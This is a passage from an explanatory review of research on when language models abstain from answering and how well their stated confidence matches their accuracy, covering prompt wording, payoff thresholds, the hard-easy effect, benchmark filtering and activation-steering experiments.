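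Between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions received one of the other 26 patterns, depending on the checkpoint, with a mean of 13.5%. The three OLMo 3 checkpoints had the most, at 30% to 40%, and no other checkpoint exceeded 9%. This difference is weak evidence about which models follow thresholds better, because the other checkpoints answered nearly everything at every threshold and so had few chances to reverse themselves.

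Some reversals may be noise. Moon used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so repeating a prompt should give the same reply. But when a model is almost equally likely to answer or abstain, changing one digit in the prompt can change its decision. OLMo 3 7B seems to make many such close decisions. When Moon switched to random sampling and asked 100 questions five times each at t = 0.75, the model made the same decision all five times on only 45 of them.

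Noise would explain reversals on individual questions, but it can't easily explain why abstention fell on average as the threshold rose, because it would push some decisions towards answering and others towards abstaining. Anyone who thinks the models were following the threshold has to suppose that reading a higher number made them more confident in their answers. Moon's design can't rule this out, though it would be odd for a warning to have that effect.

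### The same 75% in other words

Moon also compared several wordings of the instruction at t = 0.75, plus one with no threshold. These are the mean abstention rates across the 12 checkpoints.

| Instruction | Abstention |
|---|---|
| *Nature* rule, preceded by "Keep your reply to a few words." | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| *Nature* rule alone | 20% |
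| Point penalties, with 0 points for "I don't know" | 24% |
| Below 75%, reply "I don't know", which earns 0.75 points | 35% |
| "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'", with no threshold | 55% |
| *Nature* rule plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The sentence without a number produced almost three times as much abstention as the *Nature* rule. The plain request in the second row, which is close to what an ordinary user might type, produced half as much as the *Nature* rule.

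The four instructions that give exact words for abstaining have the four highest abstention rates. The instructions also differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't controlled. The "I abstain" line both supplies those words and restricts the reply to a short form, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. However, the request for brevity, which restricts the reply without supplying words for abstaining, lowered abstention.

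A single model's abstention rate can vary more than the averages show, even between instructions that state the same 75% threshold. OLMo 3 7B abstained on 97.6% of questions under the instruction in the fifth row and on 7.2% under the one in the second, counting only replies that opened by declining. Moon also gave this model a short points rule with penalties of 1, 3 and 4 for a wrong answer, which imply thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8. As the penalty rose, the model answered slightly more questions (40%, 42% and 46%).

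### Permission, payoffs and principles

Permission alone also makes larger commercial models answer far fewer questions. Zong and colleagues followed each PopQA question with a sentence that began "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'" The sentence included no threshold or payoffs. Coverage fell from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini and from nearly 100% to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, it fell from 96% to 0.2%, or about 30 of the 14,267 questions.

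The team requires a best guess after each abstention, and these guesses show whether the model declined the right questions. The prompts ask for the guess in the same reply, so the model can decline and still give its answer. This may make abstaining easier than it would be with a real user.

When the models were told they could abstain but given no threshold, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its errors but also 53% of its right answers, a selectivity of 0.345. Gemini scored 0.306. Llama scored only 0.006 because it withheld 99.4% of its right answers along with all but a handful of its errors. Only about 12% of the few answers Llama still gave were wrong, compared with 68% before, so it might have looked like a success without the forced guesses, which show how many right answers it withheld.

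Zong and colleagues' own prompt, I-CALM, permits the model to abstain, asks for a confidence figure, announces payoffs, and lists five general principles such as "Treat all topics with respect and humility." With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of PopQA questions and had a selectivity of 0.444. The team then tested different payoffs without the principles. Most of the shares below come directly from the study; those marked "about" are calculated from its published error rates and the shares of right and wrong answers withheld.

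| Correct / wrong / "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Questions GPT-5 mini answered |
|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / no payoff mentioned | 0.5 | 85% |
| +1 / −1 / +0.2 | 0.6 | 69% |
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.7 | 69% |
| +1 / −1 / +0.6 | 0.8 | 68% |
| +1 / −1 / +0.8 | 0.9 | 65% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | about 75% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 69% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | about 43% |

Mentioning a reward for abstaining lowered coverage by 16 points, although the implied threshold rose only from 0.5 to 0.6. Increasing that reward until the threshold reached 0.9 lowered coverage by another 4 points. At that threshold, 40% of the model's answers were wrong.

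Raising t, the reward for abstaining in the *Nature* rule, barely changed what the small models did. Moon's explanation is that whether a prompt rewards abstaining matters more than the size of the reward. The table supports this for rewards between 0.2 and 0.8. GPT-5 mini did respond most to the reward for abstaining, but the large effect came at a reward of 40. That is more than the payoff for a correct answer, so abstaining is always better and a model doesn't need to estimate its chance of being right. Even then, GPT-5 mini answered more than 40% of the questions.

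These figures also weaken the case that credit for abstaining explains the disagreement among the tests of large models. Such credit may explain why a model abstains more under the *Nature* rule than under a bare penalty, but it explains much less of the rise in abstention from one threshold to the next, at least if the flagship models resemble GPT-5 mini.

Parts of the prompt that didn't state a payoff had larger effects than most of the payoffs. At a reward of 0.4, adding the five principles lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 69% to 56% and raised its selectivity from 0.38 to 0.44. With the principles included, coverage was almost the same at a reward of 0.2 (59%) as at 0.8 (60%).

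Asking for a confidence figure had the opposite effect on coverage. Removing that request from the full prompt lowered coverage from 56% to 25% and selectivity from 0.44 to 0.30. Zong and colleagues conclude that stating confidence keeps the model from abstaining too broadly. Alternatively, the model may use the confidence field to express doubt instead of saying "I don't know". One extra line in the reply format changed coverage far more than moving the implied threshold from 0.6 to 0.9.

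### An extra option and a missing one

The form of a question can also make a model abstain when the prompt doesn't mention confidence. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on logic problems about whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. Every problem in the main test had a definite answer. The latest version of the study covers DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

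When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. The same addition had little effect on ordinary four-option questions. In each of four collections, the models chose "Unknown" on at most 7.4% of the questions, and accuracy never fell by more than 4.2 points.

The word used to abstain hardly mattered. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One reply included the phrase "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". Chance doesn't explain the abstentions. When the researchers repeated the problems on which a model had abstained, it abstained all three times on 66% of them.

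The team calls this "abstention inflation" and argues that the models abstain on questions they can answer. Its main evidence is that the models got about 66% of the abstained problems right once the extra option was removed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because guessing between true and false gives 50%. A model would score 66% if it could reliably answer a third of the problems and guessed on the rest. The models were right on about 79% of all the problems, so the ones they abstained on were harder than average. A user with a threshold of 75% would have wanted many of the answers to those harder problems withheld.

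"Unknown" is also ambiguous in a logic problem, since it can mean that the model doesn't know or that the premises don't settle the matter. Both problem collections include undecidable problems, for which "Unknown" is the correct label. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the reason given in at least 94.6% of cases was the problem, not the model's own ability. Some of these abstentions may therefore be wrong answers to a three-way question. Still, the models didn't choose "Unknown" indiscriminately, as they chose it much more often on undecidable problems.

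When the correct option is removed, models show the opposite failure and answer when they should abstain. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the correct choice from each of 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions, so a model should always have abstained. The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for replying "ABSTAIN" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The main measure covers only questions that a model had answered correctly all three times with the right choice present, which separates this failure from ignorance.

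The table shows how often models picked a wrong choice on those questions. The first two columns of figures use the third instruction and differ only in the penalty. The last three use a penalty of 1 point and differ in the instruction.

| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 2 | "Choose the answer format that maximizes expected score" | "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" | "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN" |
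|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 13.2% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.9% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 26.6% | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 46.4% | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

The instruction made a large difference, but the size of the penalty made almost none. This is weak evidence that models ignore stakes, because few decisions should have depended on the penalty. With 4 points for a correct answer, penalties of 0.5 and 2 imply confidence thresholds of 0.11 and 0.33. A model would abstain at both thresholds if it detected the missing answer, and answer at both if it was confident in a wrong choice.

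The instructions also differ in content. The one that worked best states that all the choices may be wrong, which is what the model has to detect. "If you are unsure" omits this, and for two of the four models in the table it did worse than the scoring rule, which asks the model to maximise the expected score. A model that has just solved the problem may be confident in its result and may still pick a listed choice because that result is missing.

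Stronger models had the same trouble. With the most helpful instruction and a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5 chose a wrong answer on 10.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. Kim and Jung ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting and Claude at a medium one, so more reasoning might have helped.

### How more abstention can look like compliance

An evaluator who tested only one threshold could easily mistake the effect of Moon's "I abstain" line for compliance with the threshold. At t = 0.75, the 12 checkpoints averaged −0.68 points per question under the *Nature* rule alone. With the line, they averaged about +0.03, slightly better than never answering. They were right on 84% of the questions they still answered, above the stated 75%. Abstention, score and accuracy all changed as they would if the models were following the threshold.

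Most of the gain required no judgement about which answers to withhold. The line reduced coverage from 80% to 9%, and dropping answers at random until 9% remained would have raised the score to about −0.08. The rest of the gain came from the models keeping better-than-average answers, but that doesn't show that they compared anything with 75%.

With the line in place, the checkpoints behaved nearly the same way at every threshold, so their behaviour at t = 0.75 only looked like obedience. They answered 7% of questions at t = 0.5 and 8% at t = 0.9, with an accuracy of 82% and 81%. At 0.9 they answered too readily, and their average score fell below that of never answering. At 0.5 they answered far too few questions. They could get 47% of the 500 questions right when forced to answer, about 235, but they answered only 37 on average, so they withheld more than 80% of the right answers they could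 have given.

A good score can be just as misleading without the line. OLMo 2 32B scored +0.33 under the *Nature* rule at t = 0.75, well above the score for never answering. But it abstained on 40%, 36% and 37% of questions at the three thresholds, so its level of caution scored well without depending on the number. Adding the line raised its abstention at 0.75 to 98% and cut its score to about +0.01.

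## How reliable is stated confidence, and why is overconfidence greater on hard questions?

The easiest way to find out whether a model can usefully estimate its own chance of being right is to ask how sure it is. The figure it gives, its stated confidence, often separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree, but on hard questions it is usually much too high.

### Ways of asking

Most studies ask for a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer, but a scale of words also works. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows a model the question, the four options and its own earlier answer. It forbids reasoning and asks for one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points.

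A model can also be asked for its confidence before it answers. *CALIBER* treats confidence before and after reasoning as different quantities, because beforehand a model can only estimate whether it will be able to solve the problem, while afterwards it has a particular answer to judge. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On mathematics, asking afterwards cut the average calibration error from 0.29 to 0.21 and raised AUROC (the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one) from 0.61 to 0.77. On logic problems, though, confidence stated before answering better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

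Stated confidence also depends on whose answer it appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

Token probabilities are a different signal. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probability of "C" with those of the other letters without asking the model how confident it is. This measures how likely the model is to write "C", which can differ from how likely C is to be correct. If the model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of "C" will be close to 1 even if the reasoning is bad. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues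 (2026) ran into this problem in a preplanned comparison in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. P(True) avoids some of this problem by showing the model its proposed answer in a second prompt and asking whether it is true. The researcher then reads the probability of the token "True".

Whether token probabilities or stated confidence is the better signal depends on its use. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared them in four models that answered without lengthy reasoning. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in most of their comparisons for GPT-4o and two Llama models. These results don't conflict, because AUROC measures how well a signal ranks correct answers above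 incorrect ones, while calibration measures how closely confidence matches accuracy.

### How current models use the scale

The early findings were fairly hopeful. *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words, and Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks. In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that models trained on human feedback were often better calibrated in words than in token probabilities. By 2024, when Xiong and colleagues asked a range of models to state their confidence, the common finding was that stated confidence was well above accuracy.

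Developers have published little recent data on calibration. GPT-4's technical report included calibration curves. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the reports of major models released since then and found no calibration metric in any it lists, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The current figures therefore come from outside studies, which use different questions and prompts.

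Many models use only a small part of the confidence scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions, and was right on 79% of them. No threshold below 100% would withhold those answers, yet at t = 0.9, where a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one −9, they would average −1.1 points each (0.79 − 9 × 0.21).

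Stated confidence still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC ranging from 0.74 to 0.88. Using a scale from 0 to 20 improved discrimination a little. Small models can be much worse. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven open models reported at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of trials.

However, not every model's confidence clusters near the top of the scale. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about land changes seen in satellite images. Gemini 3 Flash reported at least 90% confidence in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. Claude Opus 5.5 reported confidence that high in only 1.9% of its runs and was right in all of them. Its confidence averaged 72% when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, so withholding every answer below 75% confidence would remove many correct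 ones.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a similar contrast on 41 questions about financial documents, each asked three times. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, of which 94.8% were correct. This is a small study by one author at a company. Its automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong, so the true gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and accuracy is probably smaller.

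Newer models can be overconfident too. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models judged whether texts contained hallucinations, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 16 and 18 points. Calibration in that study depended more on the dataset than on the model, which suggests that the questions help explain overconfidence.

### Do models "know" when they are unsure?

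The RiskEval experiments, in which models rarely abstained whatever the penalty, also collected stated confidence. Wang and colleagues write that models often report useful or calibrated confidence but fail to act on it. The data from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) don't support the claim about calibration. At penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' average confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.94, and their calibration error ranged from 0.47 to 0.85 on a scale of 0 to 1.

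Stated confidence is much closer to actual accuracy on easier tests. For five of the models, the table gives average stated confidence followed by calibration error, both in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 / 1.8 | 94.5 / 6.6 | 88.8 / 49.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.1 / 2.3 | 85.9 / 8.9 | 67.0 / 58.0 |
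| GPT-5-nano | 81.1 / 15.7 | 67.5 / 8.9 | 50.6 / 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.7 / 3.9 | 91.7 / 25.9 | 90.7 / 84.1 |
| Gemma 3n | 99.8 / 14.8 | 80.0 / 50.9 | 87.5 / 84.6 |

GPT-4.1-mini's confidence fell by 9 points from the easiest test to the hardest, while its accuracy fell by at least 81, judging by its scores and calibration errors. Gemma 3n was more confident on HLE than on the easier GPQA Diamond.

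The confidence figures might still rank answers well. Wang and colleagues measure this by discarding the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers across the steps. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this average would equal the model's ordinary accuracy. For Gemini 3 Flash on HLE it was 0.53, while the model's score implies an accuracy of at most 0.48, so its confidence did contain some information about which answers were correct. For GPT-4.1-mini it was 0.05, slightly below the model's accuracy, so there is no sign that its confidence helped to rank its answers.

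Applying the threshold rule to stated confidence afterwards would have reduced losses on HLE, but so would withholding answers at random. All ten models would still have scored below zero. GPT-5-nano would have come closest, at −0.004, probably because its stated confidence was so low that the rule would have withheld almost all its answers. Some models' stated confidence therefore partly indicated which answers were doubtful, but no model's was a usable estimate of its chance of being right on HLE.

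### The arithmetic of difficulty

Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on every question. It has no reason to abstain at t = 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points. On easy questions, which it gets right 90% of the time, it averages 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = +0.6 points. On hard questions, which it gets right 20% of the time, it averages 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.2 points. The average loss on one hard question cancels the average gain on almost four easy ones. If hard questions make up more than about 21% of the mix, the model would score higher by never answering.

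When confidence falls more slowly than accuracy, a model can decline questions it should answer or answer questions it should decline, depending on the threshold. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on easy questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 45% on hard ones, where it is right 20% of the time. At t = 0.75 it makes the right choice on both. At t = 0.85 it declines the easy questions, which would have gained it a third of a point each on average. At t = 0.4 it answers the hard ones and loses an average of a third of a point on each.

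A model can be overconfident on hard questions without being overconfident overall if its confidence does not change with difficulty. The perfectly calibrated model in the 100-question example reported 60% confidence on every question, but was right on 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half. It was therefore 30 points underconfident on the easy questions and 30 points overconfident on the hard ones.

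### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have seen this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. To test for it in models, Michael and colleagues gave 11 of them, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, six sets of questions. Overall, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. On science trivia and reading comprehension, however, almost all were underconfident. OpenAI's o3 was right on 97.7% of the reading questions with an average confidence of 75.5%. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o was right on 36% and reported 86%. (The team dropped 54 replies such as "I'm not sure" that its scoring could not handle, which removed some of the models' doubt from the data.)

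These sets differ in more than difficulty, so the team built LifeEval, a set in which little besides difficulty varies. Given a person's sex and current age, the model estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. With a one-year margin, the models' confidence averaged 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The prompt states the margin, which indicates how hard the question is, yet confidence rose by only 46 points between these two margins while the actual probability rose by 82.

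Michael and colleagues prefer a statistical explanation. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it will be too low on easy questions and too high on hard ones, even without a general bias towards overconfidence. This explains why overconfidence increases with difficulty, but not why it averages 9 points. They attribute some of that average to the number of hard questions in their tests, and some to models lacking facts without any sign that those facts are missing.

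Other studies find the same slope in different places:

- On a graduate economics exam, in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the very hardest tasks as hard, but otherwise their ratings barely followed their own success rates.
- *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compared six models across 37 programming languages. The weaker ones overestimated their performance, while the stronger ones were better calibrated or underconfident.
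- Training for calibration doesn't necessarily remove the effect. One such model in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* was underconfident on an easy mathematics test and 23 to 52 points overconfident on three harder tests.

The results from *EarthRecord* are a partial exception. All the models tested were less accurate and reported lower confidence on questions that involved mapping than on computed ones. On the mapping questions, Gemini 3 Flash was overconfident, with 91% confidence and 66% accuracy, but Claude Opus 5.5 was underconfident, with 63% confidence and 79% accuracy.

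Discrimination can also fail on hard questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.89 on two medical tests where the model was right on 72% and 81% of questions. On a third test, where it was right on only 15%, AUROC was 0.51, which is almost chance and which recalibration can't fix. When a model is rarely right, some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses that confidence could not have predicted. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right on 41% of the same test and had an even lower AUROC of 0.41.

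Stated confidence can also rank very hard problems by how likely the model is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. It stated a probability for each before attempting it. Excluding problems that turned out to be already solved or badly posed left 87.

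| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine of the problems, while its stated confidence implied about 54. AUROC was 0.71, a rough estimate with so few successes, and the model was three times as likely to solve the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher as the rest. Someone could have used the ranking to decide which conjectures to try first, but the model solved only 24% of the problems that met a 75% threshold.

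### Does longer reasoning help?

Models that reason at length tend to be better calibrated, at least on some tasks. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that three of those five may have memorized the life tables, but the hard-easy effect remained when they excluded replies that showed signs of memorization.

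RiskEval allows a closer comparison because it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. On HLE, reasoning lowered the calibration error from 0.74 to 0.47. Average confidence fell by only 9 points, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the model getting more answers right.

Having the same model reason more is a less reliable remedy. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration improved as reasoning models worked through a problem, but forcing them to continue did not necessarily improve it further. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially worse calibrated after solving logic problems than before. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between reasoning length and confidence.

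*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could predict human experts' confidence in statements about climate. The model's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning limit increased from 0 to 384 tokens. Overconfidence here means overestimating the experts' certainty, not the model's own chance of being right.

### Do hard benchmarks exaggerate the problem?

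A serious objection to the figures from HLE is that its makers tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, reports that more than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions for human review, and that 2,500 of those became the public test. The paper also says that low accuracy is partly a result of this design.

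Such a filter can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose a model is 90% confident on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The 100 it gets wrong are the errors expected at 90% confidence, but if the filter keeps only those, the model is 90% confident and never right on the questions that remain. The filter also tends to keep questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

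The effect should be weaker for a model that took no part in the filtering. If its errors were unrelated to those of the earlier models, it would get about 90 of those 100 questions right. But Sánchez found that flagship models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 after provisional regrading. So part of the distortion carries over to later models, though probably less and less. On HLE, GPT-4o had 2.7% accuracy and 89% calibration error, while the later GPT-5 had 25.3% and 50%. The filter's weaker effect on later models could have contributed to that improvement, as could improvements in the models themselves.

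Question filtering can't fully explain why overconfidence is greater on hard questions. LifeEval sets difficulty with a life table and doesn't discard any question because a model failed on it. Sánchez made the same 41 questions harder by placing the relevant documents among irrelevant ones. According to the study's published breakdown, the amount by which average confidence exceeded accuracy rose from about 2 points to 8 for Claude Fable 5, and from 16 to 19 for GPT-5.6-sol. These changes are small and come from a small sample, but question selection didn't cause them.

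The objection also doesn't apply to the conjectures, but for a different reason. The model selected those problems by its own confidence, before anyone knew the outcome, and unlike selecting by errors, this doesn't break calibration. A calibrated model would pass that test, because about 60% of the problems it rates at 60% should still turn out to be solvable for it.

An unfiltered test could measure how much the filter adds. Researchers would draw questions at random from a large pool that no model had screened, and record the tested model's answer and stated confidence on each. They would also need a measure of difficulty that doesn't use this model's own errors. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides such a measure, the share of other models that get a question wrong. With eight models and two collections of mathematics problems, it agreed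 moderately with difficulty ratings derived from human data (rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.54).

With these data, the researchers could compare confidence with accuracy at each level of difficulty, then apply an HLE-style filter to the same pool and measure how much the gap grows. They should also check accuracy at each level of confidence before filtering. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time in the full pool but only 30% of the time on the questions left after filtering, then selection created the overconfidence on the filtered test. If they are right only 70% of the time in the full pool, the model really is overconfident by 20 points, and the filter added the rest. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

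Even if selection explains most of the gap, a stated threshold would not be safe for everyone. People who turn to a model only after failing to find an answer elsewhere are also selecting for hard questions. A model that is right on 90% of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence could still be wrong on most of the ones these people see.

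## Do models act on their own confidence?

A model's confidence is useful for abstention only if it affects the decision to answer. The strongest evidence that it does comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a study led by researchers at Google DeepMind. They describe the decision as two stages, in which the model first forms an answer and some confidence in it, then compares that confidence with a threshold. Either stage can fail, and a result like RiskEval's flat abstention curves doesn't show which one failed. The team therefore measured or manipulated the stages separately, in four phases.

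### Confidence without an option to abstain

The team turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option questions, with wrong options written by another model. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B had to choose an answer rather than abstain, and the prompt didn't tell them to reason first. The main confidence measure was the token probability of the chosen option. These probabilities were far too high, so the team rescaled them using 1,000 other questions until they roughly matched accuracy. In a separate prompt, the models also stated their confidence in words.

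The team needed to measure GPT-4o's confidence before the prompt mentioned abstention. Once they gave the model a threshold, the probabilities it assigned to the four answers already reflected its decision to answer or abstain, so using them to explain that decision would have been circular.

### Free abstention

In the next phase, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt gave no threshold but strongly encouraged caution. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry."

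GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mainly those where its earlier confidence was low. A 10-percentage-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as any of the other explanations tested, which were the question's difficulty, how easily a Wikipedia search finds relevant text, and the question's topic and wording.

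To measure difficulty, the team asked GPT-4o each question 20 times with the options shuffled and counted how often it was right. This success rate is close to GPT-4o's actual chance of being right, which is what confidence is supposed to estimate. GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence much more closely than they followed its success rate. This doesn't count against the claim that confidence drives abstention, since a model can act only on its own estimate, but it suggests that the abstentions may not be very selective.

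Given the same cautious prompt, the models also abstained at very different confidence levels. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, compared with 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. The team also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on 4% of questions. The results therefore describe models that abstain fairly readily when a prompt urges caution.

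### Changing confidence inside the model

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because something else affects both. To test whether confidence itself affects abstention, the team used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed pattern to these numbers and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

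The researchers found a pattern for confidence by averaging Gemma's activations on 25 questions where it was confident and subtracting the average for 25 where it wasn't. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the pattern could not simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers then added the pattern to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of these without this steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

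The effect is large, but the evidence that confidence causes it is weaker than it looks. The team counted Gemma as confident when it gave its best answer a much higher probability than the abstention option. The pattern therefore includes a preference for answering over abstaining, and adding that preference could reduce abstention even if it didn't change the model's confidence in its answer.

The same problem affects the team's estimate that 67% of the effect worked through confidence and 26% through a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The team measured confidence as the change in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when that gap was negative. This almost guaranteed a strong link between the gap and the decision.

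A later experiment by Kumaran, the lead author of the first study, avoids this problem. Kumaran derived a pattern from Gemma 4 31B's activations at high and low stated confidence, recorded just after the model had answered and before any prompt mentioned abstention. Kumaran then removed the part of the pattern that it shared with token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence still increased abstention. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already rarely abstained. This is better evidence that activations linked to the model's stated confidence affect abstention, although it comes from one model and 200 test questions.

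### An overcautious rule

In the last phase, the DeepMind team told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The threshold affected GPT-4o's abstention about as strongly as the model's earlier confidence did. For the small models, by contrast, Moon found that wording mattered far more than the number.

But GPT-4o didn't use the number correctly. The researchers fitted a rule to its 11,000 decisions that gives, for each level of confidence, the stated threshold at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. With both quantities in per cent, the rule is

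indifference threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

If a model followed the instruction, its indifference threshold, the threshold at which it abstains half the time, would equal its confidence. When GPT-4o's confidence is 80%, its indifference threshold is only 1.80 × 80 − 97.6 = 46.4%. It therefore abstains half the time when told to answer only if more than about 46% sure. GPT-4o is too cautious in this case, although the usual complaint about language models is that they aren't cautious enough.

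The change from answering to abstaining is also very gradual. The table gives the chance of abstaining, calculated from the fitted rule, at two stated thresholds.

| GPT-4o's confidence | Indifference threshold | Chance of abstaining at t = 0.75 | Chance of abstaining at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 89% | 93% |
| 70% | 28% | 82% | 88% |
| 80% | 46% | 72% | 80% |
| 90% | 64% | 58% | 70% |

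A model that followed the instruction and was 80% confident in its answer would never abstain at a threshold of t = 0.75 and always abstain at t = 0.9. At that confidence, GPT-4o's chance of abstaining rises only from 72% to 80% between the two thresholds.

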